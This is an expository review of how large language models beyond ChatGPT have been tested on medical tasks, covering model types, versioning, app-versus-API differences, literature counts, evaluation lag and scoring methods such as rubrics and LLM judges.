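# Comparing large language models beyond ChatGPT on medical tasks: which models have been tested and how results are reported

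## What kinds of language model are compared on medical tasks?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to predict words from a very large body of text. At the end of 2022, OpenAI's ChatGPT made such a program available to anyone with a web browser. Since then, medical researchers have tested these programs on exam questions, case histories, patients' worries and hospital notes, and have published the results. Most of the early studies tested ChatGPT. Other studies compare it with models from Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and other developers, with models that have had extra medical training, and occasionally with older programs that cannot hold a conversation.

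The terms used for these models do not reflect their range. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (Huo, Boyle and colleagues, 2025) uses "LLMs", "generative AI-driven chatbots" and "chatbots" as synonyms. It covers chatbot health advice studies, which test how well a chatbot summarises clinical evidence or gives health advice. Treating the terms as synonyms does little harm there, but it doesn't work when a comparison includes a text classifier from 2018 or a model that a hospital runs on its own computers.

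### Encoder models and generative models

Nearly all of these models use the Transformer design. A Transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a list of numbers, and adjusts each list based on other tokens in the text. Models differ in which other tokens they use for this adjustment.

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced BERT, a model that uses the text on both sides of each token. They took about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, selected 15% of the tokens at random, blanked out most of those, and trained the model to recover the originals. OpenAI's first GPT model, from the same year, learned to predict the next token using only the text to its left. Apart from that restriction, the smaller version of BERT had almost the same design as GPT.

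GPT writes by predicting the next token, adding it to the text, and repeating this until it has a full reply. Every current chatbot works this way, as do the models in Meta's Llama family. Technical papers call these generative models "decoder-only". BERT is an encoder model, which turns text into numbers. To use it for a particular task, a researcher adds a small output layer and trains the whole model on labelled examples of that task. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts the usual requirement at a few thousand examples.

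That job might be sorting, in which case the output is a probability for each label on a fixed list. It might also be finding an answer inside a passage. For this, Devlin and colleagues trained one extra list of numbers, S, to locate the first word of the answer and another to locate the last. If Tᵢ is the list for word i, the probability that the answer starts there is

P(i) = exp(S·Tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(S·Tⱼ)

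Here S·Tᵢ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The formula's sum runs over every word in the passage. The answer is always a stretch of the supplied text.

Suppose a patient writes that she takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and that her gums have started to bleed, and asks what to do. BERT as released could guess a blanked-out word in her message. After training on labelled messages, it could mark hers as urgent or routine. With suitable training, it could also pick out the relevant sentence from a warfarin leaflet. It could not write a reply or a question about her other medicines, so researchers cannot test it on giving advice as they test chatbots.

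Reviews nevertheless call both kinds "LLMs". *Large language models in medical time series analysis* (2026) and *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) both divide LLMs into encoder-only, decoder-only and encoder-decoder types. (Encoder-decoder models, such as Google's T5, use one half to process input text and the other to generate output; they are now less common.) *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes a narrower usage, in which "LLM" has mainly meant decoder-only models since the rise of ChatGPT. Both usages are defensible, but the broad one includes BERT, for which a claim like "large language models can advise patients" is false.

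Encoders and generative models are both tested on classification and extraction, though often under different conditions. *Where does it hurt?* (2025), a study of what physicians intend by each remark to a patient, trained two clinical encoders on labelled remarks. It prompted Llama, Qwen and Phi models without training them, sometimes including a few worked examples, and required them to mark every label as present or absent. *MedStruct-S* (2026), a test of extraction from scanned clinical reports, also trained its encoders, but ran most of its generative models both with and without training. Only the *MedStruct-S* design helps to separate the effect of model type from the effect of training.

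### From predicting words to answering questions

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict words across a very large body of text. This sets its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

Instruction tuning is fine-tuning a model on requests and good responses to them. It matters because predicting the next word of a web page is a different goal from doing what a user asks. A model that has only been pretrained might continue a patient's question with more questions, as a forum page would. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had contractors write example answers and rank GPT-3's outputs. They trained GPT-3 first on the written answers, then to produce outputs the contractors would prefer.

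A reasoning model is further trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, and the user can often choose how much of this it does. With retrieval, software searches the web or a document collection and adds what it finds to the prompt. This does not change the model's parameters, but the answer can draw on a guideline that was not in the training data.

### Proprietary, open-weight and medical models, and clinical products

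A proprietary model, which medical papers usually call "closed-source", is available only through its developer's service. Researchers can send it questions but cannot inspect it or keep a copy. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents two current examples, Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Medical papers tend to call these models "open-source", although the download rarely includes the training data. A hospital can run such a model without sending patient notes outside, and a researcher can use exactly the same model again years later. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has a well-known family of open-weight models. OpenAI also has an open-weight model, gpt-oss, so the developer's name alone doesn't show whether a model is open-weight.

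Readers also can't tell from a model's name how a study used it. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* covers DeepSeek-V3-0324, which has downloadable parameters, but the researchers used it through DeepSeek's public web page, just as they used ChatGPT through OpenAI's. *A cross-sectional evaluation of large language model chatbot interfaces*, a test of shingles information for patients, also used a web page to access the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An open-weight model used this way loses most of its advantage for research, because nobody outside the company can confirm what ran behind the page.

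A medical model is a generative model with further training on medical text or tasks. Recent examples are Google's MedGemma and Baichuan-M3, a Chinese model with 235 billion parameters. Both are also open-weight, a term that refers to how a model can be accessed, not how it was trained. A model without this medical training is general-purpose, whether or not it is proprietary.

A clinical AI product is a finished tool for clinicians that contains a language model. OpenEvidence, which answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature, is a current example. Huo and colleagues describe another, Nuance's DAX Copilot, which records consultations and drafts the notes inside the Epic health record system. A test of such a product measures the model, the search software and the supplier's instructions together, so a good score may be due to any of them.

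### Four meanings of "ChatGPT"

When a paper reports that "ChatGPT" answered correctly, the name can stand for any of four things.

"ChatGPT" can mean the website and app that OpenAI runs, which have kept the name while the model inside has changed many times. *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* put the same questions to ChatGPT twice, using GPT-4o on 22 December 2024 and GPT-5.6 Luna on 8 August 2026.

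"ChatGPT" can also mean the family of successive models that OpenAI releases under the name GPT. Claims that "ChatGPT is improving" are usually about this family.

Another kind is the dated version, such as gpt-5.4-2026-03-05, OpenAI's label for a specific copy of GPT-5.4. Versions do not stay available for long. In late November, less than four months after the second round of the testicular cancer study, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reported that OpenAI was retiring GPT-5.6 as GPT-6.2 arrived. A version number may also cover more than one model. In the same week, OpenAI released a form of GPT-6.2 Sol tuned for everyday conversation in ChatGPT's Chat tab, according to Europa Press' *OpenAI lanza una versión de GPT-6.2 Sol optimizada para conversaciones cotidianas* (2026).

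Last, the name can mean a version with particular settings, such as the amount of reasoning, whether web search is on, and the temperature, which controls how random the output is. Settings can easily be mistaken for separate models. Google's Gemini app offered "Gemini 3 Flash Fast" and "Gemini 3 Flash Thinking", but the closest match available to programmers was a single model with its thinking level set to low or high. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), a large medical test suite, counted the two separately, with 61 models and 71 configurations.

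A finding about one version at one setting is the narrowest of these claims and the easiest to check. When a paper reports results for "ChatGPT" without a version, date or settings, it is hard to match them to a model that still exists.

### The app and the programming interface

Researchers can question a proprietary model in two main ways. They can type questions into the web app, as a patient would, or send them from a program through the developer's application programming interface (API), which makes it practical to ask thousands. Most evaluations use the API, even though most of the public uses the app.

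*Challenges of Auditing* (Pu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) and *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) both describe how APIs and chatbot interfaces differ. Four differences matter most for medical studies.

- Hidden instructions. The app places a text of the developer's own, the system prompt, ahead of the user's question. Through the API this text is absent unless the researcher writes one.
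- Search. The app may look things up unasked, whereas the API does so only on request. Wang and colleagues could not switch search off in the Gemini app and had to ask the model, in the prompt, not to use it.
- Memory. The app can carry details from one conversation into the next. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), an analysis of users' ChatGPT logs, found sensitive health disclosures in 41% of stored memory entries. A patient's real session may therefore begin with a medical history that no test question includes.
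- Default settings. The developer chooses the app's model, randomness and reasoning effort. In April 2026 every ChatGPT account holder got GPT-5.3 Instant by default, and only subscribers could select GPT-5.4 Thinking.

ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI began releasing broadly in the US in July 2026, is a part of the ChatGPT app that can draw on a user's medical records. The API has no equivalent. When Pu and colleagues selected ChatGPT Health for 50 patient questions, it activated for only 42. The other eight were all about somebody else's health.

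These layers change what the user reads. Pu and colleagues put the same 50 questions to GPT-5.3 through the ordinary app and the API, with memory off and the available settings matched. Answers averaged 377 words in the app and 268 through the API, but the clinical content differed much less. Researchers also cannot simply copy the app's conditions. When Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated versions of the hidden instructions to their API requests, the gap in accuracy between app and API remained. The app is the better choice for studying what patients are likely to read, although tests on it are slower and harder to reproduce.

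### The tasks

Warner and colleagues assembled 30 medical benchmarks, each a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. The tasks include calculating doses and risks, correcting errors in notes, and simulated consultations over several turns. But most published comparisons use one of five tasks: answering exam questions, diagnosing from a written case, advising a patient, advising a clinician, or extracting facts from records.

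An invented case shows how the kinds of model differ. A 67-year-old woman takes warfarin for an irregular heartbeat. Her doctor prescribes the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a urinary infection. Five days later her gums bleed, and a blood test gives an INR of 6.2. The INR measures how slowly blood clots, and hers should be between 2 and 3. Understanding the case requires knowing that this antibiotic strengthens the effect of warfarin.

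| Task | What the model receives | What a good output contains |
|---|---|---|
| Exam question | The full case and five possible causes of the high INR | The letter beside "interaction with the antibiotic" |
| Diagnosis from a case | The full case, with no options | Excessive anticoagulation, with the antibiotic as the likely cause |
| Advice to a patient | "I'm on warfarin and my gums bleed when I brush. Is that normal?" | A question about new medicines, advice to arrange a blood test the same day, and the signs that call for emergency care |
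| Advice to a clinician | "INR 6.2 on warfarin, gums bleeding, day 5 of trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. What now?" | Withhold warfarin, consider vitamin K as the guideline directs, review the antibiotic, repeat the INR |
| Extraction from records | The clinic note | Completed fields: anticoagulant, warfarin; INR, 6.2; bleeding site, gums; suspected interaction, yes |

The exam question includes every relevant fact and lists the correct answer among four wrong ones. The patient doesn't mention the INR or the antibiotic, and may not know that either matters, so the model has to ask or give advice that is safe without that information. The clinician already suspects the cause and needs a plan. Extraction may need the least medical knowledge, if the doctor has already written "interaction" in the note.

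A fine-tuned encoder model can fill in the fields and, with suitable training, choose among the exam options by scoring each one. Writing the advice for the patient or clinician requires a generative model.

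## Which models have been tested, and how often?

By most counts, OpenAI's models have received more than half of all medical testing, although researchers have tried many more alternatives since 2023. The largest count, *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026), uses PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical papers. It covers papers on language models in 14 areas of medicine, from diagnosis to drug safety, published between January 2023 and June 2026. After duplicates and papers without a usable date were removed, 11,628 records remained. The quarterly number rose from 52 at the start of 2023 to 2,346 in the second quarter of 2026.

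A program searched each title and abstract for the names of 53 model families. It counted one mention for each family a paper named, for a total of 15,506 mentions. Bin Tareaf and colleagues included reviews and commentaries, so a paper that mentioned a model did not necessarily test it. Only 296 of the records (2.5%) were clinical trials or observational studies, including 84 randomised trials.

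### How concentrated is the testing?

To measure how far a few families dominate, Bin Tareaf and colleagues borrowed the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to judge whether a few firms control a market. It is the sum of the squared percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

Here s₁ is the first family's percentage of all mentions in a quarter, s₂ is the second's, and so on. If every paper named the same family, the index would be 100², or 10,000. Squaring gives large shares much more weight than small ones.

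In the first quarter of 2023, authors named only five model families, and the leading one had 72.0% of mentions. By the second quarter of 2026, they named 37, and the leader had 25.3%. The concentration index, which is the sum of the squared percentage shares, fell from 5,424 to 1,281. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equally popular families that would produce the same result, and that number rose from about 1.8 to 7.8. In the 2023 quarter, the leader contributed 5,184 to the index and the other four families contributed 240. In the 2026 quarter, the leader contributed 640 and the other 36 families together contributed about the same amount. Those 36 would have contributed only about 155 if they had split their mentions evenly, so a few of them must also be fairly popular.

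The fall in the index overstates the move away from OpenAI, because Bin Tareaf and colleagues split OpenAI's models into six families (GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-5, the o-series of reasoning models, and gpt-oss) but count Claude 1 through Claude Opus 4.5 as one. Merging two families with percentage shares a and b adds 2ab to the index. If two of the OpenAI families had 25% and 20% of mentions, merging them would add 1,000 points. The index would still have fallen, because the number of names in use grew from five to 37, but it would have fallen by less.

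Almost all of the newcomers are general-purpose models. Medical models received no mentions in the first quarter of 2023 and 2.21% of mentions in the last quarter, and their share never exceeded 2.6% in between. Over the whole period, they received 1.63% of mentions, or roughly 250. These counts can't show whether researchers avoided medical models because of cost, limited access or poor results.

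Older models are also rare. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that the newest model was from the "encoder-era" group in 198 records, 3.4% of those they could date. This group also includes generative models such as GPT-3 and BioGPT.

### Evaluation lag

A paper's evaluation lag is the time between the release of the newest model it names and the paper's own publication. Bin Tareaf and colleagues measured it in quarters of a year:

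lag = q − max r(f, q)

In this formula, q is the quarter in which the paper appeared, and r(f, q) is the quarter of family f's most recent release up to that point. The maximum is over all families the paper names.

One of the study's records is a randomised trial from the second quarter of 2026 whose abstract names GPT-4. The study lists GPT-4.1, from the second quarter of 2025, as the last release in that family, so the trial's lag is four quarters. If the abstract had also named Claude, whose last listed release came at the end of 2025, the lag would have been two quarters.

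The rule tends to understate the lag. The trial may well have used the original GPT-4 from early 2023, which would make the lag 13 quarters. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues assumed that every study used the earliest release of each model family it named, the lag grew about twice as fast.

Even under the generous rule, mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about 18 months) in the second quarter of 2026. Some of this rise would have happened whatever researchers did, because a family with no new releases gets one quarter older every quarter. To see how much, Bin Tareaf and colleagues held each family's share of papers at its 2023 level and let only the families' ages change. Mean lag would then have reached 10.92 quarters.

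Comparing the two trends shows how much researchers made up by switching to newer models. Lag grew by 0.753 quarters per quarter in the imagined case and 0.329 in reality:

1 − 0.329 / 0.753 ≈ 0.56

So switching offset about 56% of the ageing, with a 95% confidence interval of 50% to 65%.

Randomised trials had some of the longest lags. The typical trial tested a model released seven quarters earlier, compared with one quarter for the typical preprint (a paper posted before peer review). Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the gap to the choice of model. Of the 58 trials they could date, 36 (62%) tested a family that they class as discontinued, compared with 25% of studies that PubMed labels as comparisons or evaluations and 16% of preprints. When they looked only at families with a release in 2024 or later, they found almost no difference between trials and other studies, which suggests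 that the time trials take to run and publish is not the main reason for the gap.

### Is the lag really that long?

The finding about trials depends heavily on the program counting every mention of "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5. The last listed release in the GPT-3.5 family was in the first quarter of 2023, but the name "ChatGPT" also covers later models.

Another problem is that the published search pattern for GPT-4 matches "GPT-4" only at the beginning of a word, so it misses "ChatGPT-4", which then counts as GPT-3.5. This spelling is common. In *A systematic review of large language model (LLM) evaluations in clinical medicine*, Shool, Adimi and colleagues (2025) recorded 175 tests of "ChatGPT-4" and 165 of "GPT-4". So some of the 36 trials of a "discontinued" family probably tested GPT-4 or a newer model.

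The formula also favours studies that compare several models. It dates a comparison of an old ChatGPT with a new Gemini by the newer model, whereas a trial usually tests only one system. This may explain part of the difference between trials and comparisons.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues assigned the release dates by hand and call them the part of the study most open to challenge. Their list has no releases after 2025, so papers from 2026 look older than they are. It includes no DeepSeek release after early 2025 and marks Kimi, a family from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as discontinued since 2023. Yet *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test using simulated patients, included both DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2.6.

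Other limits are ones that Bin Tareaf and colleagues acknowledge:

- They searched only PubMed, which covers computer science poorly.
- They missed any model that authors named only in the methods section, and could calculate lag for only 5,775 records, about half the total.
- Some model names have other meanings. "Gemini" can be the acronym of a clinical trial, for instance. In the 11 families most at risk, they flagged 9.9% of matches as suspect.
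- The comparison that clears trials of being slow includes just 22 trials, 11 of which name GPT-4. It could detect only a large difference.

The lag still grew, by 0.237 quarters per quarter, among the 3,468 records that name a model family with a release in 2024 or later. This subset excludes papers that name only "ChatGPT", but gaps in the release list still affect it. The evidence supports a growing lag, but the average for 2026 is probably less than 18 months.

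Results can be published long after the models were tested. *MedicalAgentsBench for complex medical reasoning*, which covers hard medical questions, appeared no earlier than July 2026 but reports tests run in January and February 2025. The newest model, OpenAI's o3-mini, was a few days or weeks old when tested and about 18 months old by publication. By then, the company that hosted one of the other models for the study had withdrawn it.

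### How often do authors name the version?

Among papers that named a model family, 67.8% also gave a version, an access date, a setting or something similar in the title or abstract. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that this share rose from 38.4% in 2023 to 73.5% in 2026. The share was 83.4% for comparisons and 50.0% for randomised trials, the lowest of any type of original study.

Their conclusion that half of the randomised evidence cannot be matched to a definite version goes too far, because the methods sections, which the program never searched, may give the version. But a reader who sees only the abstract can't tell which version half of the trials tested.

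Even a version name does not always identify the exact model tested. In August 2026, OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna but kept the July versions in its Codex and Work services. Programmers can also request "chat-latest", a label that OpenAI assigns to different models over time. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) used this label to approximate ChatGPT, recorded the date (28 July 2026), and noted that the label does not identify a fixed model.

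### Why do reviews give different shares?

Three systematic reviews counted tests by reading or sorting the studies themselves. The largest, *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026), used a language model to help identify 4,609 peer-reviewed studies from January 2022 to September 2025. OpenAI's models made up 65.7% of the models evaluated, and Google's Gemini and its predecessor Bard 13.1%.

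Most of that testing was far from patient care. Chen and colleagues found 1,704 studies using exam-style tasks, 1,857 using simulated scenarios and 1,048 using data from real patients. Only 19 of the studies using real patient data were prospective randomised trials. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found 84 randomised trials, partly because their search ran nine months longer while the literature was growing quickly.

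Shool and colleagues covered 761 studies, found in January 2025 by searching titles in five databases. They counted each test of a model in a study as one instance, for a total of 1,534 instances. General-purpose models accounted for 93.55% of instances and medical models for 6.45%. The eight most common OpenAI labels on their list add up to 823 instances (54%), including 242 labeled only "ChatGPT".

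ChatGPT's share of studies is highest in the narrowest review, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which found 187 studies of eye care up to November 2024. ChatGPT was tested in 170 of them, Gemini in 58, Microsoft's Copilot in 32, Llama in 15 and the Chinese model ChatGLM in six.

| Review | Period covered | What it counts | Share of OpenAI models |
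|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | To November 2024, eye care only | Studies | 90.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | January 2022 to September 2025 | Models evaluated | 65.7% |
| Shool and colleagues | To January 2025 | Tests of a model in a study | At least 54% |
| Bin Tareaf and colleagues | January 2023 to June 2026 | Mentions in titles and abstracts | Leading group: 72.0% at first, 25.3% at the end |

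Much of the difference comes from what each team counted. When teams count the studies that tested each model, the shares can add up to well over 100%, because one study may test several models. In ophthalmology, ChatGPT was in 91% of studies, but its 170 appearances were only 60% of the 281 for all five families. The first percentage measures how likely an eye-care study is to include ChatGPT, and the second measures how much of the testing went to it.

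Any review with an early end date will also show a narrower range of models than exists now. DeepSeek released R1, the reasoning model that made it widely known, in January 2025, too late for the ophthalmology review and for nearly all of the studies that Shool and colleagues found.

The share of medical models also differs, at 6.45% for Shool and colleagues and 1.63% for Bin Tareaf and colleagues. This is most likely because Shool and colleagues included engineering and computer science sources, where the people who build medical models often publish. Classification has a smaller effect. Shool and colleagues count BioBERT and PMC-LLaMA as general models, although both had extra training on biomedical papers. Counting their 14 instances as medical would raise the medical share to 7.4%.

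Researchers' choice of model also depends on what they want to do with it. Zhang and colleagues found open-weight models in only 8 of the 165 studies that tested an existing model, but in 17 of the 22 that first modified one or built it into a new system. Modifying a model is easier with access to its parameters, whereas testing an existing one requires only a web browser, so counts of published tests partly reflect convenience.

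Reviews often reproduce this imbalance. *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice* examined 42 earlier systematic reviews. Of these, 15 covered ChatGPT alone, 15 covered more than one model, and 12 discussed language models within a broader subject, such as AI in general.

### Which recent models have medical tests?

Tests run by clinicians tend to compare a few well-known chatbots. *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support* tested ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 100 cases. *Performance of leading large language models in adhering to clinical guidelines* tested two versions of ChatGPT and one each of Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini on 70 questions about a rare thyroid cancer. Wider selections are less common, but *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* included Llama 3.1 and the medical model MedGemma alongside Claude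 and Gemini.

DeepSeek now appears regularly in such studies and is sometimes the main subject, as in the multicentre study *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*. The study cites the privacy of locally run models as a reason for the interest in DeepSeek.

The models in a comparison are not always of similar age. *Evaluation and comparison of large language model responses to patient questions*, a study of advice about the virus HPV, compared ChatGPT-5.5 Instant, from 2026, with DeepSeek-V3, first released at the end of 2024. A difference between them could be due to their developers or to more than a year of progress. Evaluation lag would not show this age gap, because it depends only on the newest model.

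Larger benchmarks cover many more models and reach publication faster. Four preprints from August to October 2026 include most of the main families in recent versions:

- *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), from August, asks questions about electronic health records. It includes Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, as well as models from five Chinese developers.
- Fang and colleagues, in September, gave 31 models from seven families 333 simulated consultations. Each model had to question a patient played by another language model, order tests and record a diagnosis.
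- Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, tested nine generative families in October, using 1,273 exam questions. They also tested 13 "decision models", a new type that picks from a fixed list of options and gives a probability for each, but writes no text.
- *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), also from October, covers 30 models and is unusual in including five medical families.

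Some of these models were very new when tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, and Fang and colleagues published their results for Astra by the end of that month, which is a lag of zero on Bin Tareaf and colleagues' measure. Results can appear this quickly because benchmarks don't require patients and preprints don't have to wait for peer review. Even so, all four preprints came out before GPT-6.2.

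The table gives the type of each main model family and examples of where researchers have tested it. It shows only coverage, so a family with more tests is not necessarily better.

| Family and developer | Type | Examples of versions and tasks | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | Proprietary, general-purpose; gpt-oss is open-weight | GPT-6.1 Sol on exam questions; GPT-6 Astra in simulated consultations; ChatGPT-5.5 Instant on patients' questions | Freyer and colleagues; Fang and colleagues; *Evaluation and comparison of large language model responses to patient questions* |
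| Claude (Anthropic) | Proprietary, general-purpose | Sonnet 5.5 on exam questions; Opus 5.5 in simulated consultations; Opus 5 on health records | Freyer and colleagues; Fang and colleagues; *CliniCARE-Bench* |
| Gemini (Google) | Proprietary, general-purpose | 3.8 Flash on exam questions and in simulated consultations; 3 Pro on laboratory cases | Freyer and colleagues; Fang and colleagues; *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support* |
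| Grok (xAI) | Proprietary, general-purpose | Grok 4.7 in simulated consultations | Fang and colleagues |
| DeepSeek (DeepSeek) | Open-weight, general-purpose | V4.1 Flash on exam questions; V4 Pro in cancer care; R1 on thyroid cancer guidelines | Freyer and colleagues; *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*; *Performance of leading large language models in adhering to clinical guidelines* |
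| Qwen (Alibaba) | Mostly open-weight, general-purpose | Qwen3.8-27B on exam questions; Qwen 3.7 Plus on health records | Freyer and colleagues; *CliniCARE-Bench* |
| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | Open-weight, general-purpose | K2.5 on exam questions; K2.6 in simulated consultations | Freyer and colleagues; Fang and colleagues |
| GLM (Zhipu AI) | Open-weight, general-purpose | GLM-5 on exam questions; GLM-5.1 in simulated consultations | Freyer and colleagues; Fang and colleagues |
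| Llama (Meta) | Open-weight, general-purpose | Llama 4 on exam questions; Llama 3.1 on HIV care | Freyer and colleagues; *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* |
| Mistral (Mistral AI) | Mostly open-weight, general-purpose | Medium 3.5 on exam questions | Freyer and colleagues |
| MedGemma (Google) | Open-weight, medical | MedGemma-27B on HIV care | *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* |
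| Baichuan-M, HuatuoGPT and other medical families | Mostly open-weight, medical | Baichuan-M2 and HuatuoGPT-o1 in cancer care | *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* |
| BERT and its descendants | Encoder models, some with medical training | 88 instances in studies up to January 2025, 34 of them the original BERT | Counted by Shool and colleagues |

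## How are models scored, and when is a difference between them real?

Most comparisons reduce each model's answers to a single score. Different scoring rules can rank different models first, and even under the same rule, a lead of a few points may be due to chance.

### Accuracy, ratings and readability

On a multiple-choice test, the usual score is accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. Random guessing earns about 25% when there are four options and 10% when there are ten, so 60% on a ten-option test can reflect more knowledge than 60% on a four-option test.

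Written advice can't be marked against an answer key, so many researchers ask clinicians to rate it from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). Suppose three clinicians read a reply to the woman on warfarin whose gums bleed, and rate it 5, 4 and 2. The mean is 3.7 and the median, or middle rating, is 4. Neither shows that one clinician rated the reply only 2, perhaps because it didn't mention a blood test.

Yang, Ko and Woo, in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, reviewed 71 studies in which people rated models' answers. Panels generally had five members or fewer, and the most common raters were clinicians from a single specialty. Many teams wrote their own rubrics, and they defined qualities such as accuracy and completeness differently. A mean of 4.2 in one study and 3.9 in another is therefore weak evidence that the first model is better. Comparisons within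 one study are fairer, provided that the same clinicians rate every model. If a strict clinician rates only Gemini and a lenient one rates only Claude, Claude may score higher even if its answers are no better.

Studies of patient information often use standard scales as well. DISCERN, developed in the 1990s for leaflets about treatment, has 16 questions, such as whether the text describes the risks of each treatment. A rater scores each question from 1 to 5, for a total between 16 and 80. Some questions are about sources and dates, so a chatbot reply can lose points for missing references even if its advice is sound. PEMAT, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, measures whether people can understand a text and whether they can tell what to do next. The rater agrees or disagrees with a series of statements, and the score is the percentage of applicable statements the rater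 agrees with, so agreeing with 12 out of 15 gives 80%.

Readability formulas need no rater at all. The Flesch–Kincaid formula estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

A readability score doesn't measure whether advice is right. "Call your clinic today and ask for a blood test" has 10 words and 12 syllables, which gives a reading grade of 2.5. "Take two more of your warfarin pills today" scores 3.8, which is also very easy to read, but following it could cause a fatal bleed.

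### HealthBench and rubric points

A rubric replaces the overall rating with a list of criteria, each worth a set number of points. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. It contains 5,000 conversations, some written by people trying to make a model fail and some generated by a program. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the conversations cover 26 specialties and 49 languages. Physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for them, with a median of 11 per conversation.

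*OPD Before RL* (2026), a paper on training models with rubrics, reproduces part of one case. A user has a sore neck from leaning over a phone and wants to fix their posture. Three of the criteria are:

- +9 for direct instructions on relieving the strain and improving posture
- +6 for suggesting less texting and more calls
- −5 for failing to advise professional help if symptoms such as tingling or weakness get worse

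The third criterion describes a fault, so a reply that "meets" it loses points. The score for a conversation is

score = (points for all criteria met) / (sum of the positive points)

If these were the only criteria, a reply with good posture advice and nothing else would score (9 − 5) / 15, or 0.27. A reply with none of the three would score −5 / 15, or −0.33. The overall score is the average across conversations, limited to between 0 and 1. Every conversation has equal weight, however many criteria it has.

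*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) gives a range of −10 to +10 points for a single criterion. Because the points are added together, good advice can outweigh a dangerous error. In a rubric with 40 positive points, a reply that earns all of them but loses 10 for an error scores 30 out of 40, or 0.75.

Scoring one model on HealthBench takes tens of thousands of verdicts on whether a reply meets a criterion, so OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as an LLM judge (a language model that grades other models' answers). To check the judge, OpenAI collected physicians' verdicts on the same replies. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed these 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians.

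OpenAI measured agreement with a statistic called macro F1. For one type of verdict, such as "met",

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of times the judge correctly labeled a criterion "met", FP is the number of times it wrongly labeled one "met", and FN is the number of times it wrongly labeled one "not met". Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". It is more informative than plain agreement because physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met. A judge that always chose "met" would agree with them 77% of the time, but its macro F1 would be about 0.44. GPT-4.1's macro F1 was 0.709.

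OpenAI also found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other, between 55% and 75% of the time. That is a fairly low bar, since physicians who graded the same reply on the same criterion were split in 22.5% of cases. The check also covers only 34 widely shared criteria, so it is weaker evidence of how well GPT-4.1 applies the thousands of criteria that were each written for a single conversation.

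Differences in how strictly physicians grade explain little of their disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the identity of the physician accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts and the criterion for 15.8%, with the rest depending on the particular case or on chance. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer test cases might raise agreement a little.

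Two HealthBench scores may also come from different judges. Warner and colleagues included HealthBench in Medmarks but replaced GPT-4.1 with the cheaper GPT-5 mini as judge, so their scores are not directly comparable with OpenAI's. Changing the judge does not always matter. *Health-SCORE* (2026) graded the same systems with GPT-4.1 and with o3, a reasoning model. The accuracy score rose from 0.644 to 0.686 with GPT-4.1 and from 0.650 to 0.688 with o3, though both judges came from OpenAI.

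### Successors to HealthBench

OpenAI has since released HealthBench Professional (The Decoder, *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*). It has 525 cases in which clinicians, rather than patients, consult the model, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). Its score adjusts for length because longer replies have more chances to meet a criterion.

*ClinConsensus* (2026) is a Chinese benchmark with 2,500 cases, each with 30 criteria. It uses two judges, GPT-5.1 and a small Qwen model trained under physicians' supervision.

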